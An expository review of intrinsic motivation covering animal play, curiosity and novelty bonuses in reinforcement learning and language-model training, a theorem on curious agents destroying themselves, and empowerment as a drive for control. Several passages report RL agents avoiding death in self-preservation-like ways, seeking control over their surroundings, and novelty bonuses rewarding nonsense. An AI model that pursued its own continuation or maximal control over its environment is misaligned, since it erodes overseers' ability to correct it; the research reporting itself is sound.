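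Hunger also has inconsistent effects on play. Extra food made wild meerkats play more, but Mason's two chimpanzees still played when hungry, and apes sometimes play most in the tense period just before keepers feed them. An immediate threat usually stops play, while longer hardship may reduce it, leave it unchanged or increase it.

Age has a more regular effect. Domesticated rats begin to play-fight at about 17 days old and continue until sexual maturity, according to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*. Adults of most species play much less than their young, although adult bonobos, chimpanzees, elephants and dogs do play. Even adult rats keep some desire to play, since those that have been living alone still come to prefer a place where they met a partner.

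Animals might play less as they grow up because they have already learned what play can teach them. Galpayage Dona and colleagues provided a rare test of this explanation by giving balls to bees of different ages that had never encountered them. Bees at most three days old rolled the balls 11 times on average, and bees more than ten days old rolled them 4 times. The older bees had just as much to learn about the balls, so their lower interest seems to depend on age rather than mastery. But older bees also forage more, so they may have rolled the balls less because they were busier.

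### Wanting to wrestle and wanting to be capable

The evidence that animals want to play is strong, at least for young rats. They return to places where they have played, work for the chance to play again, and find company without play less rewarding. Their desire seems quite specific, involving a partner that plays back and contact with particular parts of the body, and it grows within hours of the last bout.

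A rat that simply likes wrestling would behave the same way in every test above. The results therefore don't show that rats want to become more capable in general, or even that they keep track of what they can and can't do and use that information to choose what to do next. The tests can't rule out a general desire for capability either, because the rats were offered play, company or food, but never a chance to become more capable in some unrelated way.

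In one possible experiment, researchers would keep young rats apart for a day and give some of them a cage full of levers and latches that open doors and switch on lights. These rats could learn to control their surroundings but would get no food for it. Each would have a counterpart in an identical cage where the doors and lights operated at the same moments, whatever the counterpart did, so it would get the same sights and sounds without the control. The researchers would make sure that both groups got equally tired.

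Then all the rats would get a partner. If rats play because they have a general desire for capability or control, those that had spent the day mastering their cage should wrestle less than the others, much as a rat that has just eaten one food wants less of another. If they want wrestling itself, both groups should wrestle the same amount.

A difference between the groups would not show whether rats value capability or just enjoy making things happen. To find out, researchers could teach rats to work two kinds of latch that they enjoy equally. Both kinds would also open doors in a larger enclosure, leading only to more things to climb and move. The researchers would then let the rats discover that one kind no longer opened anything in the enclosure, and return them to a cage where they could practise on either kind.

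A rat that enjoys working latches should keep using both kinds, whereas one that values what it is able to do should favour the kind that still opens doors, starting on its first visit, before it could learn this preference from further practice. The researchers would also need to check that the rat was not just practising to reach the climbing frames, for example by repeating the test after it had lost interest in them.

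## Agents trained with bonuses for novelty and learning

A programmer writes an artificial agent's reward formula, so researchers can read it rather than infer what the agent finds rewarding from its behavior, as they must with a rat. The formulas for novelty and learning bonuses differ mainly in how they estimate what the agent has yet to learn.

### Counting visits

An agent can simply keep count of where it has been. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a standard bonus of this kind:

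bonus = β / √N

Here N is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state, and β is a weight. An estimate based on N observations typically has an error proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus is proportional to how uncertain the agent should still be. If β is 1, the bonus falls from 1 when N is 1 to 0.5 when N is 4, 0.1 when N is 100 and 0.01 when N is 10,000, but it never reaches zero.

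Exact counts are little help in most video games, because the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore used a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens the agent has already seen. If the estimate is ρ before the agent sees a screen again and ρ′ afterwards, the screen's "pseudo-count" is

ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A screen whose estimated probability rises from 2% to 2.97% has a pseudo-count of 2. If the estimate rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model had little left to learn about such screens.

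An agent given a bonus based on pseudo-counts learned to navigate 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 50 million frames. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

### Rewarding surprise

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own mistakes. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, summarise the design: the agent predicts the next state, and a curiosity unit measures the distance between that prediction and what the agent then observes. Modern versions look like this:

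bonus = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) is a compact description of the next screen and f(s, a) is the agent's prediction of it from the current screen and action.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game score, yet they scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers computed φ. Random agents are a weak baseline, and they still beat the curious agents in some games, such as *Ice Hockey*. The bonus worked well in *Breakout* because each brick the agent hits makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games to guide players through them. If so, curiosity may be less successful elsewhere.

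The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, so dying had no direct effect on the reward. The agents tended to avoid it anyway, because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. Behaviour that looks like self-preservation can therefore come from curiosity alone, but only where dying leads somewhere predictable. If it had led to an unfamiliar level, the same bonus would have encouraged it.

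### Montezuma's Revenge

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent an odder prediction task. One neural network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. Another network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

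The numbers mean nothing, but f̂ copies them well only for screens like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. These are the average scores in four games where points are hard to find:

| Game | No bonus | Bonus for error in predicting the next screen | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
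| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

This was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One run visited all 24 rooms. Even agents trained without the game's score as a reward consistently found more than half of the rooms.

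The improvement over pseudo-counts may come as much from the scale of training as from the bonus, since most of these agents trained on about 2 billion frames. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, and pseudo-counts matched the newer ones, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. But the comparison left out other techniques that Burda and colleagues used with their bonus, so it may underrate their method.

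The bonus also gave the agent little foresight. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. The agent needs two keys for the final pair of doors, so it has to leave two easier doors shut. It rarely did, because opening them brought an immediate reward. Any value the agent placed on its future options was usually too small to outweigh that reward.

Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. This looks like risky play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent still earned a bonus for these positions because they are hard to reach, so it had seen them less often than safe ones.

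### The noisy television

Rewarding surprise fails when something is impossible to predict. If a maze contains a television that shows random static, the agent can never learn what the next picture will be, so its prediction error stays high and it can earn more reward by watching than by exploring.

This "noisy-TV problem" accounts for the score of 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

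Random network distillation is less vulnerable to noise because f always gives the same output for the same screen, but each burst of static is still a new screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) notes that methods like this can need massive amounts of data before they filter out the noise.

Schmidhuber had proposed a solution in another 1991 paper, which was to reward improvement instead of error:

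bonus = error before learning − error after learning

In a partly random artificial environment, his agent could outperform earlier systems that used methods such as random search. Hou and colleagues reward the drop in the logarithm of the error, so an agent that cuts its error from 8 to 4 earns ln 8 − ln 4, or about 0.69. The agent earns nothing from the static if its error there is 100 both before and after learning, and nothing from a door it already understands.

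The error varies by chance, so comparing it with the error of a single earlier prediction can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something. Hou and colleagues therefore train a separate network to estimate what the average error in that situation was before the last update. Their agent explored more of a noisy maze than agents with other bonuses did, and it scored higher in noisy Atari games.

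Rewarding learning progress doesn't work with every learner, though. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) compared ten bonuses and found that simple ones based on the amount of learning kept the agent from being distracted if its predictors could detect when they had finished learning. If a predictor kept adjusting to static, those adjustments would keep counting as progress.

Of these bonuses, learning progress comes closest to a reward for competence. But it rewards only improvement, so an agent that has mastered a skill gets no bonus for maintaining it.

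### Agents that choose their own tasks

Autotelic agents, which set their own goals, often fail to reach them. Aubret and colleagues describe hindsight experience replay, a technique that lets such an agent learn from failure. An agent that aims for the kitchen and ends up in the hall can treat the attempt as a successful trip to the hall.

Learning progress can also help the agent decide what to practise. Suppose that after some practice its success rate has stayed at 0% on one task, risen from 40% to 55% on another, and from 98% to 99% on a third. It should spend most of its time on the second task, where it improved most.

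Four well-known open-ended systems choose tasks in different ways:

- POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It makes altered copies of the courses, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, and tries walkers from one course on another. Some walkers mastered courses that the researchers could not solve by training on them directly.
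- XLand, from Google DeepMind in 2021, generated about 700,000 games in 4,000 simulated worlds and filtered them by difficulty as the agents improved. The final agent scored at least some reward on every test level that humans could solve.
- OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses a weakness of learning progress, which is that an agent can make progress for ever on trivial variations of a task. It asks a language model which of the learnable tasks are also interesting.
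- Voyager, also from 2023, has the language model GPT-4 propose tasks in the game *Minecraft*, write programs to carry them out, and save the ones that work. It found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier methods.

In POET and XLand, a program outside the agent selects the tasks, and the agent receives an ordinary reward for doing them. The overall system is designed to produce novelty, but the agent gets no direct reward for seeking it. Voyager doesn't change GPT-4's weights, so it can't train new desires into the model. An agent can therefore acquire a wide range of skills without being rewarded for curiosity.

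### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers often train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Usually only the final answer earns a reward, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives this as one reason exploration is hard in this setting.

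Models given standard training tend to settle on a few familiar approaches. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The training raises pass@1, but for large k, it can lower pass@k below the original model's.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that it finds surprising:

bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log p

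Here T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and p is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. Dai and colleagues capped the bonus so it could never outweigh the penalty for a wrong answer. A model with 4 billion parameters then averaged 50.6% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2% without the bonus. The gain depended on reducing the bonus later in training, because the average was again 48.2% when they kept its weight constant.

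*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a model for answers whose internal activity differs from that of its other answers to the same problem. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a model trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model with standard training solved in 256.

A novelty bonus can also reward nonsense. In a separate test, the measure used by Tuyls and colleagues stopped helping when they made the model's word choices much more random, probably because it counted incoherent answers as novel. *ExTra* (2026) deals with this by rewarding novelty only among correct answers.

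Even that restriction may not be enough. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, added a bonus from random network distillation to standard training and gave it only for correct answers. They report average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 43.4% | 61.1% | 28.0% |
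| Standard | 45.6% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| Standard, with the novelty bonus | 45.1% | 62.2% | 29.2% |
| Separate explorer and student models | 51.8% | 66.5% | 34.8% |

The bonus lowered accuracy by about half a point. It also made the models worse than the originals on tests of general abilities such as knowledge and logic, which a reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure.

Punjwani and Goldblum's result seems to conflict with the gain that Dai and colleagues found, possibly because Punjwani and Goldblum kept the weight of this bonus fixed. Dai and colleagues saw no average gain with a fixed weight either. The two teams also measured novelty differently, so the fixed weight may not be the whole explanation.

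Punjwani and Goldblum got much better results by giving the bonus only to separate "explorer" models. They kept the shortest acceptable correct solution to each problem, up to 500 per round, and trained a student model to imitate these solutions. They then trained the student on correctness alone. The bonus may affect the explorers' motives. The student never receives it, but could still pick up habits from the solutions it copies.

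Researchers have also used novelty to train agents that operate software. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), an action scores 1 if it makes a web application run code that the agent had not triggered before, and 0 otherwise. The training data came from 86 applications. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead uses prediction error, a signal also used for novelty bonuses, to steer a language model away from unfamiliar answers.

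### Exploring a dangerous world

In a video game, a dead agent starts again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that cannot. They make three main assumptions:

1. The agent comes with a guarantee that it will eventually behave optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
2. The environment never restarts.
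3. In the real environment, no course of action leads to almost perfect rewards for ever. They call this the "No Heaven" assumption.

"Optimally" here means only as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal if it makes the best of it. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any event the agent could cause will either happen or become inaccessible. An agent that could destroy itself will therefore eventually do so or lose the ability to. They call losing this ability incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself.

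The proof begins with the assumption that the agent tries some plan n times and then never tries it again. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, the next attempt would bring perfect rewards forever. An agent with the guarantee must do well in that world too, so it can't give up on the plan. The same argument applies after every attempt, so the agent tries every plan infinitely often. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

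Even an agent that explores less and less can be certain to be destroyed eventually. Suppose an agent explores on day n with probability 1/n, and each exploration has a 1% chance of destroying it. It has about an 87% chance of surviving a million days, but its chance of surviving for ever is zero. If it explored with probability 1/n² instead, it would have about a 98% chance of surviving for ever, but it would explore only a finite number of times and lose the guarantee.

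An agent can reasonably give up that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe one that can always take a safe action with a reward of 0.5. Another action has a 50% chance of always giving 0; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, above the safe action's 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so it should stop, even though it may miss the higher reward.

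They also propose an agent that explores by letting a mentor act for it, which makes its exploration only as safe as the mentor. The agent asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

Animals can't restart either, and some die while playing, as some of the fur seals did. But natural selection favours animals that do well enough over a short life in worlds like those of their ancestors, not in every conceivable world. A young animal can therefore leave many things untried, and an immediate threat usually stops it playing. Some also play under a parent's protection, though a mother who lets her infant choose its own games provides a different kind of protection from a mentor who chooses each exploratory action.

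Most of the agents in this section also fall outside the theorem, because they train in simulations that restart and nobody has guaranteed that they will behave optimally everywhere. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a curious agent will destroy itself, but it means that designers can't promise both safety and eventual optimal behaviour in a world they know almost nothing about.

### When the bonus fades

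Most of these bonuses fade if the agent's surroundings stay the same, because visit counts rise, prediction errors fall and learning progress stops. Dai and colleagues measured this decline in another version of their method. They trained several predictors to estimate whether an unfinished answer would be correct, and rewarded the language model where the predictors disagreed. The average disagreement fell steadily during training.

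The bonuses therefore differ from a rat's appetite for play, which grows within hours when the rat has no partner. After an agent has visited a room a hundred times, the count bonus for that room is a tenth of its original size, and a long break does not raise it.

There are exceptions besides the noisy television:

- Some designers add noise on purpose. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a bonus that stays fairly large however thoroughly the agent has explored, because the method keeps injecting noise into its own predictions.
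- Some bonuses have no long-term memory. Tuyls and colleagues compare each answer only with others in the same batch. Eight identical answers would each earn roughly an eighth of the maximum, and eight completely unrelated ones would each earn close to all of it, in the thousandth batch as much as in the first.
- Some bonuses use a fixed standard of novelty. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers that would surprise a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. An answer that surprised the copy once will always surprise it.
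- Rescaling can hide the decline. To keep rewards on a consistent scale, the researchers behind random network distillation divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its total varied. If that estimate shrinks along with the bonus, the agent may keep receiving rewards of a similar size.
- New surroundings renew the bonus, and an open-ended environment can keep supplying them.

The agent may also keep exploring after its bonus has faded, because the bonus has already changed its policy. If developers freeze the policy while the bonus is still large, any exploratory habits it has learned will remain. If they keep training the agent on the task reward alone, we expect those habits to weaken wherever exploring hurts its performance on the task.

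## Agents trained to maximise control: empowerment

A reward for being in control can stay high as an agent gets to know its surroundings, whereas novelty bonuses usually shrink. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment, which is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can pass to its later observations.

### Control measured in bits

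Mutual information is how much observing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Suppose somebody in another room presses one of four buttons, and each button turns on a lamp of a different colour in your room. Without seeing the lamp, you would need two yes-or-no questions to find out which button was pressed. Seeing the colour makes both questions unnecessary, so the colour carries 2 bits of information about the button. If two of the buttons turned on a red lamp and the other two a blue one, the colour would carry only 1 bit.

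For empowerment, the buttons are the agent's possible actions, A, and the lamp is what the agent observes afterwards, O. In state s,

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [H(O | s) − H(O | A, s)]

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first H is large when the agent could bring about many different observations, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, p(a). Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a channel, and here the channel runs from the agent's actions to its observations.

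Take an agent on a grid that can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. It always observes its own position, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Nothing is random, so the second H is zero and empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach:

| Where the agent is | Cells within one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
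| Beside one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Locked cell | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

The corner shows why the formula needs a maximum. Three of the five actions leave the agent where it is, so if it chose all five equally often, its next position would carry only 1.37 bits. The maximum is 1.58 bits, which the agent reaches by choosing actions so that it ends up in each of the three cells equally often. The agent doesn't have to behave this way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the maximisation "a device for scoring the state" rather than a prediction of behaviour.

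Random outcomes add no empowerment. If a trapdoor drops the agent into one of 100 cells at random, whatever it does, its next position is uncertain by log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits whether or not we know the action, so its empowerment is 6.64 − 6.64 = 0 bits. For the same reason, a television showing static has no appeal for an agent that seeks empowerment. Partial randomness reduces empowerment. A two-way light switch provides 1 bit if it always works, 0.53 bits if the lamp does the opposite 10% of the time, and 0 bits if it does the opposite half the time.

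Most researchers calculate empowerment over more than one step. On open floor, the agent has 25 sequences of two actions, but they lead to only 13 different cells, so its two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits. In a 10-by-10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe in their 2013 introduction to the subject, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits at the worst position, where the agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits at the best, where it could reach 46.

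Empowerment can fail to distinguish between places if the horizon is too short or too long. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a small locked room scores the same as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent that could reach every cell of the maze from every other would score 6.64 bits everywhere and have no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this second problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

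The agent's sensors matter too, because empowerment only includes control that the agent can observe. In another grid, the agent could push a box. If it could see the box, its empowerment was highest nearby, where it could affect both its own position and the box's. Every position scored the same when it couldn't see the box. A designer can therefore change what an agent seeks by changing what it can observe. An agent scored only on control over its own position wouldn't seek out tools unless they helped it move.

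### Estimating empowerment

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. If the world is partly random, the agent also needs the probability of each outcome of each sequence, and must then search for the best way of choosing among the sequences.

In a world without randomness, a sample of the sequences may be enough. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tried random sequences and counted the different states they led to. This works badly when some states are hard to reach. Suppose an agent can reach ten states, but 91% of sequences lead to one of them and 1% to each of the other nine. After 100 random sequences it finds about 6.7 states on average, so it estimates its empowerment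 at roughly 2.7 bits instead of 3.32. The states it misses could be the most useful, such as those behind a door with a complicated latch.

A further difficulty is that physical movement is continuous. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that empowerment can then depend on how finely the agent measures the result. For example, a robot arm that can stop anywhere along a metre has about 6.6 bits of control if its sensor distinguishes centimetres, and about 10 bits if it distinguishes millimetres. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles continuous movement by assuming that small changes in an action have proportional effects and that the sensor is slightly noisy.

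To train neural networks, researchers often use a variational lower bound, an estimate that on average cannot exceed the true value. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende applied this method to empowerment in 2015. A second network, q, looks at the states before and after an action and guesses what the action was. Then

I(A; O | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | s, O)]

where I is mutual information and E is an average over the agent's experience. The inequality holds because the best possible guesser would make the two sides equal, and any other guesser does worse.

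If the agent on open floor chooses its five actions equally often, H(A | s) is 2.32 bits. An untrained network that gives each action a probability of 20% adds log₂ 0.2 = −2.32, for a total of 0. When the network gives the correct action a probability of 80%, the total is 2.32 − 0.32 = 2 bits, and with perfect guesses it is 2.32 bits. In the locked cell, the network can never do better than 20%, so the total stays at 0.

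Training improves the guesses and adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total. Neither step requires listing every action sequence, so the method works for larger problems. But the estimate can be too low where the network has had little training. Salge and colleagues describe a similar problem with learned models of the world, where an agent may avoid an unexplored place because it mistakes its own ignorance for randomness. This is roughly the reverse of an agent getting stuck in front of a noisy television.

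The lower bound also changes what the agent is rewarded for. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between going to states where the agent could have a lot of control and using nearly all the control available there. Under the lower bound, a child with a box that makes four sounds would get the full 2 bits only by making all four about equally often, and would get nothing for repeating one sound. This version could explain why children use the control they have, but not why they eventually tire of a toy.

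### Balancing, building and learning skills

Salge, Glackin and Polani report that researchers have used empowerment to control pendulums and a physical robot. Seeking empowerment naturally leads an agent to balance a pendulum, even though nobody has told it to, because small pushes lead to very different outcomes when the pendulum is upright. A weak motor can move a hanging pendulum only slightly to either side, but it can keep an upright one in place or let it fall in either direction.

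This success depends on the designer wanting something that also happens to give the agent options. If the designer wanted the pendulum to hang still, nothing in the agent's objective would lead it to do that. As Salge and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction, an agent that only maximises empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves it with little control.

The 2014 experiments let an agent rearrange a three-dimensional block world inspired by *Minecraft*. The agent had an exact model from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Agents with different bodies produced recognisably different structures. When the world contained hazards, the agent first made sure it would survive and then made more of the world accessible.

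A dead agent can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero, which gives an agent that maximises empowerment a reason to avoid death. The curious Atari agents that Burda and colleagues trained also avoided dying, but only because death sent them back to a familiar screen. An agent that seeks empowerment would avoid death even if it led somewhere new, provided its model was accurate and its horizon was long enough to include the danger.

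Skill discovery uses the same mathematics to teach an agent a set of behaviours. In a version Karol Gregor and colleagues proposed in 2016, the agent receives a random label, say a number from 1 to 16, and acts for a while. A network then predicts the label from where the agent ended up, and the agent gets a higher reward if the prediction is correct. If the network always predicts all 16 labels correctly, the agent has learned 16 distinct skills, or log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In 2018, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues used a related method to train simulated robots, which learned to walk and jump without any reward for doing so.

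However, the 4 bits don't measure how useful the skills are. A robot that can stop in 16 slightly different poses gets the same reward as one that can reach 16 different rooms, as long as the network can distinguish the poses. A designer can discourage this by limiting the network's input, but then the designer decides which differences matter.

More recent work uses empowerment to prepare agents for new tasks. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses it as a training signal for agents before they learn a specific task. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's concepts, and values each one by how many more goals it lets the agent plan for, relative to the resources needed to keep it. A language model that scored its own proposed concepts this way kept a small library that transferred better to new problems and used fewer tokens.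 But the model could only score concepts it had proposed, so a narrow set of proposals limited the method.

### Control and plasticity

An agent that seeks control may also cut itself off from things it could learn. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as the amount of information that flows from an agent's observations into its later actions. Empowerment is the amount that flows from its actions into its later observations. Since an agent's actions are the environment's inputs, the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's empowerment is how much her play influences Bob's, which is also Bob's plasticity.

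Abel and colleagues prove that the two quantities share a limited budget. Over any one stretch of time,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

where m depends on the length of the stretch and on the number of possible actions and observations. If an agent can only see whether a light is on or off, for instance, m is about 100 bits over 100 steps. An agent that used all of it to control the light would have none left for responding to it.

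Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At the left end, the lever does nothing and a hidden random process switches the light. At the right end, the lever controls the light completely, and the rooms in between mix the two. A mouse that wants control should go to the right end and stay there, but it will then learn nothing about the hidden process, even if that process gradually changes.

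We should be careful about drawing conclusions for learning in general. The budget limits the influence a particular agent actually has, whereas the grid example measured the influence it could have. The budget also applies only within one period, so an agent can alternate between learning and control. Plasticity is always zero in an environment with no randomness, so a mouse learning its way around an unfamiliar but unchanging maze would count as having none. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring changes in the agent's memory or beliefs would avoid this odd result.

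Even so, the mouse illustrates a difference between empowerment and play as Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff describe it. If play prepares animals for things going wrong, they need to get into situations they don't fully control, which a drive for control alone would discourage.

### Do people explore in order to gain control?

Some of the best evidence comes from *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players combine elements to make new ones. They start with water, fire, earth and air and can eventually make 720 elements, but only about 1.3% of the possible combinations work. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than four million attempts by 29,493 players. The game gave them no outside reward.

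Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it could help to make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. They used neural networks to estimate which combinations would seem promising to someone who understood the words, then compared each combination a player chose with a random one available to that player. Empowerment predicted the choices better (with a weight of 0.38) than a preference for rarely used elements did (0.22). Players were also more likely to continue after making an empowering element. Success itself made them less likely to continue, possibly because players like to stop after a success.

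Much of the effect may come from players choosing combinations that they expect to work, since a failed combination adds no empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the weight of empowerment was still positive but only 0.08. That test used the game's true structure instead of the networks' estimates, so this weight isn't directly comparable with the one based on those estimates.

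Two smaller experiments had the same underlying structure. In one, 97 people played with ordinary words and pictures, and empowerment again predicted their choices. In the other, 98 people played with scrambled pictures and meaningless names, and the effect disappeared. Players with no idea what "froint" or "snay" might lead to can't seek out the more empowering one, so this result shows that the strategy requires knowledge, not that players stopped wanting options.

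The study leaves open whether players value options for their own sake. A player who wants to collect as many elements as possible has a strong instrumental reason to make "human" early. In the experiment with ordinary words, people were paid for each new element, so options were useful to them as a means, and they behaved much like the unpaid players online. I think the evidence that people take future options into account is good, but it does little to explain why they do.

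*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a simplified *Minecraft*. The analysis covered 24 adults and 26 children, who played for up to 20 minutes without a score or instructions about what to achieve. Some agents trained on a reward for novelty, others on a reward for visiting diverse states, and others on a hand-made reward for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements. The agents needed more than 100 times as much experience as people to perform similarly.

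Lidayan and colleagues calculated how diverse each player's visited states were, how much new information the player gained, and the player's empowerment. Players who explored more successfully tended to visit more diverse states and have higher empowerment, but information gain had no consistent relationship with success. Many actions in Crafter do nothing, so a player can gain plenty of information by trying pointless ones. State diversity rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment kept rising. The researchers therefore suggest rewarding diverse states early in training and empowerment later. They did not train any agent on empowerment, so the suggestion is untested in Crafter.

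The link between empowerment and success results partly from how empowerment was measured. Lidayan and colleagues estimated control from the transitions each player had experienced, treated untried actions as giving almost no control, and added up the estimates over all states. A player's total therefore rises as the player discovers what actions do. Achievements in Crafter mark the meaningful changes that a player can control, so a player who unlocks more achievements should usually score higher on empowerment, whatever their motive.

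The agents' results confirm that a high empowerment score need not reflect a drive for control. Agents trained on the hand-made reward scored about the same as those trained on novelty, and both groups scored higher than the children. Another possibility is that exploring well depends on setting goals. Among ten children who talked to themselves often enough for their speech to be analysed, those who more often said what they were trying to do tended to unlock more achievements (correlation 0.8), though with so few children this is only weak evidence.

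### Learning what causes what

Gaining control and learning about causes are closely related. On a common view in philosophy, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, so an agent that finds out which of its actions reliably change what it observes is learning about causes. Gopnik (2024), in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, proposed that this link could connect theories of causal learning, which usually assume that the learner wants an accurate picture of the world, with reinforcement learning, which assumes that it wants rewards.

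Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, go further and argue that an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment. Whether it does depends on what empowerment means. An agent that discovers it is locked in a cell has a better model but still can't leave the cell. A gambler who learns that blowing on dice doesn't affect them will believe he has less control than before. The claim is more convincing if empowerment means what an agent can deliberately bring about, because an agent that doesn't know what a lever does can't use it on purpose.

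Infants seem to enjoy control. In experiments from the 1970s that Yiu and colleagues review, a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to make it move. In similar experiments, babies kept making the movement even after they stopped watching the result, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when their own actions consistently produced the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. This is better evidence that control itself is rewarding than the rat studies provide, because those studies never separated control from the sights, sounds and contact that came with it. Still, a baby who enjoys making a mobile move doesn't necessarily want control in general.

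Yiu and colleagues also tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults with three cartoon machines that turned stars into other stars. The first always made the same size, the second made a size that depended on which slot the star went into, and the third made random sizes. Only the second machine gives any empowerment over size, and its three slots give log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. When asked to make an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the correct slot on that machine, so they evidently recognised control when a task required it.

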